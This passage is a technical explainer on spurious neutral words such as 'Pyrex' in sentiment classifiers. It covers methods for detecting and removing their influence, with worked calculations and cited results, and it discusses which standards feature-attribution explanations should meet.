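A reader would label "my Pyrex dish cracked in the oven" negative whatever the brand. Dependence on the brand name is therefore a fault in a classifier meant to detect opinions, even though the association between brand and label in the pooled dataset is far too strong to be due to chance.

For a forecast, it is possible to calculate how far the association can weaken before the word does harm. The regression trained on "Pyrex" alone gives each review with the word a 70% probability of being positive. If $s$ is the share of these reviews that are positive in the new setting, the average loss is

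$$-s\ln 0.7 - (1-s)\ln 0.3$$

This equals 0.693, the loss from ignoring the word, when $s$ is about 0.60. Below that share, using the word makes the forecast worse, so the association can become harmful before it disappears or reverses.

The harm depends on what the shop does with the labels. If it sends negative reviews to a safety team, the team could miss a mild description of a shattered dish because the brand name led the classifier to label the review positive. If it uses the labels to compare brands, "Pyrex" will look better than a rival that has identical reviews but whose name carries no positive weight. The comparison would then partly measure the brand's share of positive reviews in the training data.

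#### "Spielberg"

Replacing the director's name leaves the opinion in most reviews unchanged. The exceptions are sentences that use the name as a standard, such as "he's no Spielberg", where an obscure director's name would weaken the criticism. Eisenstein likewise says that the sentiment of a review should not change with the actors' identities, although it may well be associated with them.

The association may also fail for new films. Wang and Culotta warn that if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may label its reviews positive because they mention him. A studio using the classifier to follow the first reviews would then misjudge the film's reception. Someone sorting an archive of old reviews faces less risk, because the mix of his films there is already fixed.

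#### "Typo"

Replacing "typo" with a harmless noun changes the label a reader would give, so a book-review classifier is right to treat the word as negative. It should still respond to context, because "not a single typo" is praise. The association may also fail outside book reviews. In reviews of spelling software, "it catches every typo" is a compliment, so a classifier moved from book reviews to software reviews would need to be checked again. If it fails there, the developers of good software would be harmed most, because their favourable reviews would be classified as negative.

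#### "Portions"

"Small portions" is a complaint about a restaurant, but "small candles" probably isn't. The word "portions" helps determine whether "small" is a criticism, so it is somewhat necessary for the negative label. It is hardly sufficient, because "we shared two portions of chips" expresses no opinion.

The swap question therefore needs two sets of sentences. In sentences that call portions "small" or "generous", replacing "portions" with an unrelated noun should change the classifier's output, but replacing it with "servings" should hardly change it. In sentences that merely mention portions, no neutral replacement should matter. If "portions" still shifts the output towards negative in these sentences, the classifier has probably learned that people who mention portions tend to complain, and that part of the dependence is a fault. It would hurt restaurants whose customers mention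 portion sizes without complaining about them.

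## Finding such words across a vocabulary and removing their influence

A swap test examines one noun at a time. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, whoever maintains the classifier needs a faster way to choose which nouns to test, and then a way to correct any undue influence the tests find.

### Matching sentences that differ in one word

Wang and Culotta searched the training data for natural versions of the swap test. For each sentence containing a given word, they looked for the most similar context in a sentence without it. They compared up to five words on either side, using BERT's representations. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its closest match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. A phrase about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of someone called Kevin, and both sentences were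 positive.

The estimated effect of word $w$ is the average difference between the labels in these pairs:

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of a sentence with the word (1 for positive, −1 for negative), $y_{s^*}$ is the label of its match, and $N$ is the number of sentences with the word.

Poor matches make the estimate unreliable. In the pooled dataset, 70% of the "Pyrex" reviews are positive, so their average label is 0.40. If every match is another glassware review, the matches also average 0.40 and the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. If the matches are no better than random reviews, they average about −0.02 and the estimated effect is 0.42, which merely reproduces the word's association with the label. Wang and Culotta saw this problem in the film reviews, where neutral and opinion words could have very similar estimated effects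 but differed in how closely the matches resembled the reviews containing the word.

They therefore trained a second classifier to estimate the probability that a word is spurious. Its inputs include the effect, several measures of match quality and the word's weight in the sentiment classifier. The training labels were the annotators' judgements of strongly weighted words, of which 34% were spurious in the film reviews and 54% in the Kindle reviews. Match quality was more informative than the effect itself, with a coefficient of 1.3 against 0.8 in the film reviews.

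The word classifier's AUC (also called AUROC) was 0.78 for film reviews, 0.66 for Kindle reviews, and as high as 0.82 for one of two datasets of toxic messages. Labels from one domain also worked in another. The AUC was 0.74 when a classifier trained on Kindle words was tested on film words, and 0.70 in the other direction. With 200 to 300 labelled words, the method can put a long list into a useful order. But an AUC of 0.66 means that the classifier puts a genuine word and a spurious one in the wrong order in about a third of comparisons, so a person should still read the list before deleting anything. Many of the errors were opinion words too rare to have a good match.

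### What removal gains and what it costs

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the sentiment classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured results separately for the minority group and for the majority group, where a word's association points to the right label. On the minority group, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 points for Kindle reviews. On the majority group, it fell by about 20 points in both datasets. Because the majority group was larger, the combined result gradually declined.

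Some loss on the majority group is unavoidable, because the classifier had been getting those sentences right partly by recognising names. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the mix of texts. If removal costs $a$ points of accuracy on the majority group and gains $b$ points on the minority group, overall accuracy rises only when the minority group's share is greater than

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

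Suppose that removing "Pyrex" lowers accuracy by 5 points on positive reviews that contain the word and raises it by 10 points on negative ones. Removal then improves overall accuracy on "Pyrex" reviews only if more than a third of them are negative. In the pooled dataset 30% are negative, so accuracy falls by half a point. In a shop where 70% are negative, it rises by 5.5 points.

Keeping only words from a general sentiment lexicon is a cruder alternative. Wang and Culotta tried this with 7,802 opinion words and got an AUC 0.05 to 0.2 lower than with their own method.

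Remedies that change the training procedure also trade average accuracy for accuracy on the worst group, to varying degrees. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) compares several that don't need group labels. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. On toxic comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.1% to 69.3% and lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points. On sentence pairs, it gained 4.5 points on the worst group and lost 3.5 on average.

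In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the feature occurs equally often with each label. It can also make the model more susceptible to other spurious features. In a review classifier, for example, "casserole" could take over part of the weight of "Pyrex" once "Pyrex" is removed. Their analysis covers linear models with more parameters than the data can determine. They also found that robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data, can remove spurious features without reducing overall accuracy.

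### Ranking words by attention

The method of Wang and colleagues needs no labelled words, but it does need reviews from a second domain. It starts from BERT's attention weights. If a word receives attention $a$ in a review, its signed score is

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a \cdot p_{\text{pos}} & \text{if the review is classified as positive} \\ -a \cdot p_{\text{neg}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

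where $p_{\text{pos}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$ are the classifier's probabilities for the two labels. The importance of word $t$ is then

$$\hat I_t = \log \frac{\bar a_t}{\sum_u \bar a_u} - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the word's average signed score, the sum runs over the vocabulary, $c_t$ is the number of occurrences and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for rare words. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 10 replaced 44% of the top 50 words.

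The sign comes from the prediction for the whole review, so it doesn't show which way the word itself moved the prediction. Suppose "thermometer" always gets an attention of 0.05 and has no effect on the output, but 90% of the reviews that mention it are classified as positive with near certainty. Its average score is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.04. Suppose "good" gets an attention of 0.08 and does raise the output, but also appears in complaints such as "not as good as my old one", so only 70% of the reviews that mention it are classified as positive. Its average score is 0.08 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.032, which ranks it below "thermometer".

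The logarithm further distorts the ranking. If the averages over the vocabulary have a positive sum, a word with a negative average has no logarithm and so no rank. This may be why the published top words for all three datasets include words of praise and neutral words but no words of criticism.

#### Comparing datasets and replacing synonyms

Wang and colleagues used two further steps to separate neutral words from opinion words. First, they ran the same classifier on a second dataset, rescaled the importance scores in each dataset to between 0 and 1, and subtracted each word's score in one dataset from its score in the other. They compared film reviews with Yelp reviews, and kitchen reviews with electronics reviews. "Excellent" is important in both datasets of a pair, while "Pyrex" is important only in the kitchen reviews.

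The next step replaces each remaining word with synonyms and related names from word embeddings and two knowledge bases. If accuracy hardly changes, the word counts as genuine and leaves the list. A favourable review of a TV remote mentioned the writer's iPhone in passing, and changing "iPhone" to "ipod" made the prediction negative. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that annotators judged not to determine the sentiment.

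| Dataset | Attention alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The two steps help find neutral words. When Wang and colleagues started from integrated gradients instead of attention, the final shares were similar, at 34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp. They did not report this comparison for kitchen reviews, where neutral words were by far the most prominent.

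Synonym replacement has the same weakness as swaps within a category, so the method could wrongly classify "Pyrex" as genuine if it tries only rival glassware brands as replacements. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when predictions change, because removing the brand's positive signal causes errors in favourable reviews and corrects errors in unfavourable ones. Measuring the average shift in log-odds instead would avoid this second problem.

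### What masking the words achieved

Wang and colleagues masked the words that annotators had confirmed as shortcuts, either in the training reviews, in the test reviews, or in both. The table shows accuracy in percent when the training and test reviews came from different datasets.

| Training and test data | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to kitchen | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
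| SST-2 to electronics | 84.3 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| Kitchen to SST-2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Kitchen to electronics | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Electronics to SST-2 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| Electronics to kitchen | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The largest gain, from kitchen reviews to film reviews, is 1.4 points. The SST-2 accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 872, the size of its development set, so this gain amounts to 12 sentences. A second training run might have changed the result by as much.

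These gains are small for words that supposedly dominate the classifier's decisions. Many of the words may have received attention without affecting the output. Or the classifier may have depended on them, but "casserole" and "oven-safe" carried the same information after the masking. The test is also insensitive because film reviews rarely mention Pyrex or Cuisinart, so depending on those words would cause few errors. The results therefore don't prove that the classifier ignored these nouns, but they also don't support using the attention ranking to measure dependence. "Pyrex", ranked fifth, is best treated as a candidate for a swap test.

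A more relevant test used kitchen reviews that contained the masked words. Accuracy was 99.15% both before and after masking in training. The retrained classifier correctly labelled 0.24 of the reviews that the original had got wrong. This figure must be a proportion, not a percentage, because 0.24% of so few errors would be less than one review. Masking in training thus corrected about a quarter of the old mistakes and introduced about as many new ones. Retraining with a different random seed would probably also have corrected some of the old mistakes, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

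Their experiment on another task shows why a smaller gap between groups can be misleading. A classifier that distinguished surgeons from physicians by their biographies was 5.5 points more accurate for women than for men. Masking during training reduced the gap to 0.9 points, mainly by lowering accuracy for women from 99.5% to 92.4%.

### Necessary and sufficient words

Even with good matches, a word's estimated effect depends on the other words in the sentence. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, point out that "excellent" has little effect in a sentence that also says "marvelous", because the sentence remains positive without it. They grouped sentences from Kindle reviews by the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, excluding the word under study. The average effect of a positive word was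 0.55 when the numbers were equal and 0.24 when there were three more positive words than negative ones. Discarding words whose estimated effect falls below a threshold could therefore remove genuine opinion words that tend to occur together.

Their method, CPNS, ranks words by necessity and sufficiency. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive label with the word and $p_0$ the probability without it, given the rest of the sentence. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

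$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \text{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

In an invented example, adding "excellent" to a sentence without other praise raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95. The effect is 0.45, the necessity 0.47 and the sufficiency 0.90. In a sentence that already contains "marvelous", adding "excellent" raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.98. The effect and the necessity drop to 0.08, but the sufficiency is still 0.80. For "Pyrex", $p_1$ and $p_0$ should be equal, so necessity and sufficiency should both be zero, but they will be only if the model that estimates these probabilities hasn't learned the shortcut itself.

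The formulas also require that a word never push towards positive in one sentence and negative in another. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation breaks this rule. Nouns such as "portions" break it too, so the method is unsuitable for words that matter mainly in combination with others.

CPNS treats the top-ranked words, ideally about 20% of the candidates, as genuine. It then trains the classifier so that removing the other candidates barely changes its representation of a sentence, while removing genuine words changes it a lot. (The paper prints this part of the loss with the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) When BERT was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, CPNS raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points across six combinations of food and film reviews. A version based on Wang and Culotta's matching gained 1.3 points on average, compared with 2.4 for CPNS.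 Accuracy on the original datasets also rose slightly. Cheng and colleagues did not test the minority group separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer errors on misleading nouns.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) applies necessity and sufficiency to the features in a network's last layer instead of to words. This could help when many different nouns express the same topic.

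### Keeping words near their original neighbours

Fine-tuning can move a neutral noun close to opinion words in a network's internal representation. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* shows this with Amazon reviews selected so that "book" went with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". Fine-tuning on film reviews that had not been deliberately selected similarly moved "Spielberg" near "exquisite" and "remarkable".

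The researchers scored each word by taking its 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and measuring how much the average probability of a positive label changed between the two sets. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on unselected ones. "Film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 both times.

The score requires no labelled words or second domain. Annotators agreed that 53% of its top 50 words for SST-2 were unrelated to the label, compared with 32% for the method of Wang and colleagues. But the words they confirmed as unrelated for film reviews included "not" and "problem". Masking "not" would turn many complaints into praise, so such a list needs careful checking before use.

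To prevent the drift, the researchers restricted how much fine-tuning could change the network. They compared freezing the network, penalising changes in its word representations, penalising changes in its weights, and prompt-tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs and leaves the network itself unchanged. They also tried retraining only the last layer on unselected reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column covers reviews containing "book" or "movie" from data without the planted association.

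| Training | Reviews with the planted association | Reviews without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 |
| Frozen network | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Penalty on changed representations | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Penalty on changed weights | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Prompt-tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 |
| New last layer, 5% of the unselected reviews | 93.6 | 83.1 |
| New last layer, all unselected reviews | 93.4 | 88.9 |
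| Fine-tuning on unselected reviews only | 94.8 | 95.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier did little better than guessing when the noun no longer reliably predicted sentiment. The penalty on changed weights recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on the original kind of review by only 0.4 points. This is one of the best trade-offs in the literature on neutral words, but the planted association was far stronger than that of "Pyrex", and a milder one leaves less accuracy to recover. The penalty also relies on the pretrained network being neutral about the noun, so it can't remove an association that a brand already had before fine-tuning.

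### Penalising outputs that differ with the noun

Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss when the classifier's outputs differ between texts with and without some attribute $Z$. They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The conditional penalty compares texts with the same true label $Y$:

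$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

The marginal penalty ignores the label and compares all texts with $Z=1$ to all texts with $Z=0$.

The conditional penalty is the right one for reviews labelled by their writers' ratings, because the writer's opinion comes before the text and shapes it. A perfect classifier would mark 70% of the "Pyrex" reviews as positive, compared with 49% of the others. The marginal penalty would count this difference against it even though every prediction was correct, but the conditional penalty would not. The marginal penalty suits some tasks in which the text influences the label, such as predicting how many readers will find a review helpful.

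Veitch and colleagues tested the conditional and marginal penalties on clothing reviews in which altered forms of "the" and "a" were associated with the rating. With the conditional penalty, switching these forms changed only 1.4% of the predicted labels, with little effect on accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy fell.

In a more natural experiment, they reversed the usual roles, so that the classifier had to predict whether a product was clothing and ignore the reviewer's sentiment. The conditional penalty made the output less sensitive to swapped adjectives, while the marginal penalty made it more sensitive. The conditional penalty also kept accuracy steadier when the association between sentiment and category changed, though accuracy on the original mix was somewhat lower.

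Too strong a penalty can make the classifier useless. In a test on sentence pairs, it led the model to give every example the same label, which satisfies the penalty perfectly. Equal distributions also don't guarantee that the prediction for each review stays the same, so a swap test is still necessary. The choice of $Z$ matters as much as the choice of penalty. If $Z$ records only whether a review contains "Pyrex", the classifier can still use "casserole", so the product category is usually a better choice where the shop records it.

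### Why balancing words one by one fails

Balancing the data seems simpler: discard positive "Pyrex" reviews until half of those that remain are positive. In the pooled dataset this leaves 150 positive and 150 negative reviews with the word. But 70% of the other glassware reviews are still positive, and a classifier that recognises glassware from other words will now learn that "Pyrex" makes a glassware review less favourable than usual. In a regression with an input for the product group, the result is easy to calculate:

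| Reviews | Positive | Negative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassware, with "Pyrex" | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Glassware, without "Pyrex" | 3,150 | 1,350 | 0.85 |
| Appliances | 1,500 | 3,500 | −0.85 |

The weight of "Pyrex" is the difference between the first two rows, −0.85, and was zero in this regression before balancing. The word now has a large negative weight but almost no association with the label, so balancing has turned it into something like a suppressor.

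Balancing the product groups works better, though it discards 4,000 of the 10,000 reviews. Keeping 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative reviews of each group removes the advantage of glassware words in general. "Pyrex" then appears in 150 positive and 150 negative reviews and gets a weight of zero.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot fully solve the problem. Their argument about word pairs such as "very good" also applies to longer combinations. If the longest text has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words makes each complete text equally common with both labels, which leaves a classifier nothing to learn. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the shortcuts and still leaves enough signal.

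Results on filtered benchmarks support their doubts. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, excludes examples that existing models could easily answer. The first models scored 47% on it, but later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky attribute such gains to larger models picking up ever subtler associations. The scores alone don't prove this, because larger models may also understand more.

Their other objection is that balancing discards useful knowledge, for example that people are usually happy to receive a gift. But a classifier that must always choose a label will rely on such defaults too much. They gave RoBERTa a sentence saying that, to the writer's great surprise, a film was different from what they had expected. Readers can't tell from this whether the surprise was pleasant, yet the model labelled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, and three explanation methods all ranked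 "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some shortcuts, and they make an exception for social biases, where there is good reason to stop a model from learning the association at all.

Rewriting texts avoids the loss of data, but someone still has to choose which words to balance. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite training texts until the frequencies and positions of words were similar across labels, which improved results in fact checking and language inference. However, the method doesn't distinguish neutral words from opinion words. In a sentiment dataset, it could make "excellent" equally common in praise and complaints, which would remove evidence the classifier should use.

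### Averaging over edited copies

When retraining is impossible, the remaining option is to change the texts and combine the predictions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second language model to write a copy of each text for every value of the shortcut, such as each brand. The final prediction is a weighted average:

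$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s \, p(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the copy with value $s$, $p$ is the original classifier's probability, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1.

Suppose a classifier has weights of 0.89 for "Pyrex", 0.70 for a rival glassware brand and −0.70 for a toaster brand, and the words other than "Pyrex" in a review have log-odds of −0.5. The review gets a probability of 0.60 and a positive label. Replacing "Pyrex" with the rival brand gives 0.55, and replacing it with the toaster brand gives 0.23. The average of all three is 0.46, which makes the label negative. The average for the two glassware brands alone is 0.57, which keeps it positive. The substitutes therefore have to come from outside the category, as in a swap test.

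Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights give texts the same ranking as the best predictor that ignores the shortcut. The predicted probabilities can still be too high or too low, so the usual 0.5 cutoff may need adjusting on a labelled sample. They also propose weights based on the probability the language model assigns to each copy, with three checks that replace them with equal weights when they seem unreliable. On two text classification tasks and six language models, the combined method beat other test-time corrections and often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data.

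The proof assumes that the shortcut shifts the log-odds equally in every text. This is reasonable for "Pyrex" but not for "portions", because replacing "portions" in "small portions" would change what the review says. Each extra copy also adds a request to the classifier.

### Choosing a remedy and checking it

The choice depends mainly on access to the model and on what else is known about the reviews.

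| Situation | Remedy to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining is possible and the reviews have product or topic labels | Balance the labels within each topic, or add the conditional penalty | Balancing discards reviews, and the penalty needs tuning |
| Retraining is possible, the nouns are unknown and several domains are available | Compare word rankings across domains, confirm the nouns with swaps, then mask them and their close relatives in training | Related words may take over |
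| Retraining is possible, the nouns are unknown and there is only one domain | Penalise changes to the pretrained weights | It leaves associations from pretraining in place |
| The weights are accessible, but full retraining is too expensive | Retrain the last layer on a small balanced set | The inner layers keep the association |
| Only the outputs are available | Average over substitutes from several categories | It needs several requests per review |

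Two other recent methods help when nobody has sorted the reviews into groups. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns that UNMASK had confirmed as the groups for last-layer retraining. On toxic comments, this matched the worst-group accuracy achieved with hand-labelled groups. On sentiment, where UNMASK had confirmed no patterns, retraining on the unconfirmed ones did not help, which supports testing whether a model depends on a pattern before trying to remove its influence. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) presents CHORD, which divides the examples within each class in several ways and tests which divisions reflect a misleading cue. It improved worst-group accuracy on language, image and speech benchmarks.

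In GPT-2, switching off the attention heads that carried an actor's name to the sentiment prediction also worked, but this requires tracing the circuit first, which few people will have done for their own classifier.

Overall accuracy on a random test sample is a poor measure of any remedy's success, because it can fall when the remedy works and stay the same when it doesn't. The following measurements are more useful.

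1. Repeat the swap test on the same reviews before and after the change, with substitutes from inside and outside the category. The average shift should move close to zero.

2. Run swaps for related nouns such as "casserole". If their shifts have grown, the classifier has replaced one shortcut with another.

3. Replace opinion words with their opposites, for example "excellent" with "terrible". The output should move as much as it did before.

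4. Report accuracy separately for the majority and minority groups, and give the number of reviews in each.

5. Train a control with the same settings and a different random seed, or with equally common neutral words masked. Any improvement that also appears in the control didn't come from removing the noun.

The minority group is often small, so it helps to compare the two classifiers review by review. Suppose that, on 150 negative "Pyrex" reviews, the new classifier corrects 20 of the old one's mistakes and makes 8 new ones. If the change had no real effect, corrections and new mistakes would be equally likely, and the difference between their counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3. The observed difference of 12 is 2.3 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence of an improvement. With 10 corrections and 4 new mistakes, the difference would be only 1.6 standard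 deviations, and it would be sensible to collect more negative reviews that mention the brand.

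## How an explanation should present a neutral word

Most people who read a classifier's explanations don't test or repair it. If they see "Pyrex" with a high score and nothing else, they have to guess what the score means. Researchers also disagree about this, with some wanting the score to show what the model uses and others wanting it to show which words carry information about the label. Under a stricter, causal standard, only words that help determine the label would get credit.

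### Three standards for a score

A faithful explanation must give a high score to any word the model uses, however odd the word looks. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* defends this standard for debugging and cites medical imaging, where heat-maps revealed that classifiers had learned to recognise doctors' marks and tags. A method that scored those marks at zero because they have nothing to do with the disease would have hidden the fault.

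Haufe and colleagues argue that a word should get a score of zero unless it is associated with the label, meaning that the label is more or less common among texts that contain the word than among texts that don't. This rule excludes suppressors such as "Britain", which a model uses only to cancel noise in the count of "great", but not "Pyrex", which is associated with the positive label in the pooled dataset.

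Under the causal standard, a word counts as important only if changing it would change the label a careful reader gives. This is close to what most people expect from an explanation of sentiment, and it suits anyone who wants to influence opinions as well as predict them. For example, printing "Pyrex" on more dishes would not please more customers, even if the word predicts positive reviews.

| Word | Faithfulness to the model | Association with the label | Causal relevance to the label |
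|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent", which the model uses | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| "Pyrex", which the model uses | Credit | Credit | Zero |
| "Pyrex", in a model that ignores it | Zero | Credit allowed | Zero |
| "Britain", a suppressor | Credit | Zero | Zero |

An explanation that reported only causal relevance would look the same whether a classifier relied on "Pyrex" or ignored it. To see the fault, the reader needs to compare the word's causal relevance with a score that faithfully reflects how much the classifier relies on it.

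### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn their view into a formal requirement, the statistical association property. If $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$ and $Y$ is the label, then

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The requirement forbids a nonzero score for a word without an association but allows a zero score for a word with one, so a method that scored every word zero would satisfy it. Haufe and colleagues therefore present it as necessary, but not sufficient, for a useful explanation.

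Wilming and colleagues argue that someone who hears that a feature is important will assume it is associated with the label. This assumption is false for a suppressor, and acting on it can do harm. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict performance, or it may be subtracting differences between men and women from some other feature so that sex no longer affects the result. A regulator needs to know which the model is doing, but a faithful score is the same in both cases.

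They also object to the usual tests of faithfulness, in which researchers delete a high-scoring feature and see whether accuracy drops. Deleting a suppressor lowers accuracy, so a method that highlights suppressors passes these tests. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that a model can use a suppressor without performing worse. Image classifiers that had learned to discount a watermark unrelated to the label did equally well on images without the watermark.

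A method based on association can give a nonzero score to a word that the model ignores, because association is a property of the data. In the regression where the product group has a weight of 1.69 and "Pyrex" has a weight of zero, the covariance that Wilming and colleagues recommend is still about 0.04 for "Pyrex", because the word occurs only in glassware reviews, which have higher outputs.

A word can also help determine the label without being associated with it, as "delicious" and "wasn't" do in the balanced version of Eisenstein's grammar. Under the property, neither word could receive a score. Wilming and colleagues leave such combinations to future work. They also concede that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the label, and that it is unclear what score they should get when they aren't.

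The association standard is therefore a sound warning about how to read a score, but a poor replacement for it. An explanation can easily follow the warning by showing the label shares next to the faithful score, without changing the score.

### cc-Shapley

A proposal from February 2026 tries to exclude suppressors without giving up on combinations. In the version of Shapley values that Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, start from, a feature's contribution is the change in the expected label when its value becomes known. If $S$ is a set of other features whose values are already known, the change is

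$$I_S(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, S] - E[Y \mid S]$$

and the Shapley value averages this over all possible sets. The new method, whose name is short for "causal context Shapley", replaces it with

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

Here $do(S)$ means setting the other features to their values instead of observing them, which cuts the link between those features and their usual causes. The averaging stays the same, and $X_j$ is still only observed.

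Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast beforehand. Glucose is 85 plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 129 therefore suggests diabetes after a breakfast with 10 grams of carbohydrate, but is normal after one with 110 grams. Ordinary Shapley values give carbohydrate a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes. This happens because, among patients with the same high reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. Setting the glucose level by hand would give no information about breakfast or diabetes, so this apparent link disappears and carbohydrate gets a score of zero. The information about breakfast still contributes to the score for glucose.

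The "Great Britain" example works the same way. Suppose half of all reviews mention the country. In a negative review that mentions it, ordinary Shapley values, with the label coded as 0 or 1, give −0.25 each to "great" and "Britain". cc-Shapley changes only the value for "Britain", which becomes zero.

The change makes no difference for "Pyrex". If the product group affects both the opinion and the mention of the brand, the word raises the expected label by 0.20 when nothing else is known and by zero once the product group is set. Its score under either method is the average, 0.10. The formula uses the true label, not the classifier's output, so this score does not describe any particular classifier. cc-Shapley could help a shop study its reviews, but it cannot show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

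An earlier method, do-Shapley, sets $X_j$ as well. Martin and Haufe point out that it gives every feature a score of zero when the label causes the features. Reviews labelled by star rating are such a case, so even "excellent" would get zero.

#### What it requires and what the experiments found

Calculating the scores requires a causal graph that shows which variables influence which. Martin and Haufe assume that no hidden variable affects more than one variable in the graph, and that each variable keeps the same meaning throughout the data. Both assumptions are doubtful for words. Few datasets record everything that makes a customer mention a brand, and "great" means different things in "great film" and "Great Britain". The scores also take a lot of computation. In a model with ten words, each word has 512 possible contexts, and each context requires fitting two models.

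They prove that, given such a graph, a feature scores zero if no open path connects it to the label. They tested the method in three settings, none involving text.

One experiment used 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight features each, and compared one feature's regression coefficient with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature was an effect of both the first feature and the label, as glucose is an effect of both breakfast and diabetes, observing its value often changed the coefficient a great deal, while setting its value left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm had inferred the causal graphs from the data, which is possible for linear systems with the right kind of noise but much harder in general.

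In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, while cc-Shapley gave it the expected positive score. In a dataset of real measurements of eight proteins, one protein had a slight positive association with the target on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley kept the positive sign. We have no independent record of the correct scores for the proteins, so this result shows only that the two methods differ as the theory predicts.

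### Choosing a standard by its use

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that no single standard suits every purpose. It compares the interventional and conditional versions of Shapley values on two tasks.

The first model predicted the risk of loan default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by interventional score and again by conditional score, then replaced as many as ten features, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one gave high scores to features that the model barely used. An applicant who wants a different decision therefore needs scores that reflect how much the model uses each feature.

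The other task was to find the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional version found more of those genes. The model had used a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional scores spread the credit to others in the group. A biologist wants to learn about the genes and has little interest in which ones a model happened to select.

The same division applies to reviews. Someone checking a classifier for shortcuts, like the loan applicant, needs the interventional score. A market researcher who wants to know which topics go with satisfied customers may prefer a measure of association, but could get it more simply by counting labels, without a classifier. Chen, Janizek and colleagues add that conditional scores can give credit to a sensitive attribute that a model excludes but reconstructs from related features, though they note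 that checking the correlations directly would also work.

### Why filtering makes explanations less useful

A simpler way to avoid puzzling explanations is to remove the puzzling words using a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with their usual sentiment. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, gives "furniture" as an example of a neutral entry. A filter that keeps only words listed as positive or negative would remove "furniture", "thermometer" and "utensils", along with any brand the lexicon doesn't list. The remaining explanation would look sensible, but it would be the same whether the classifier's weight for "Pyrex" was 0.89 or zero.

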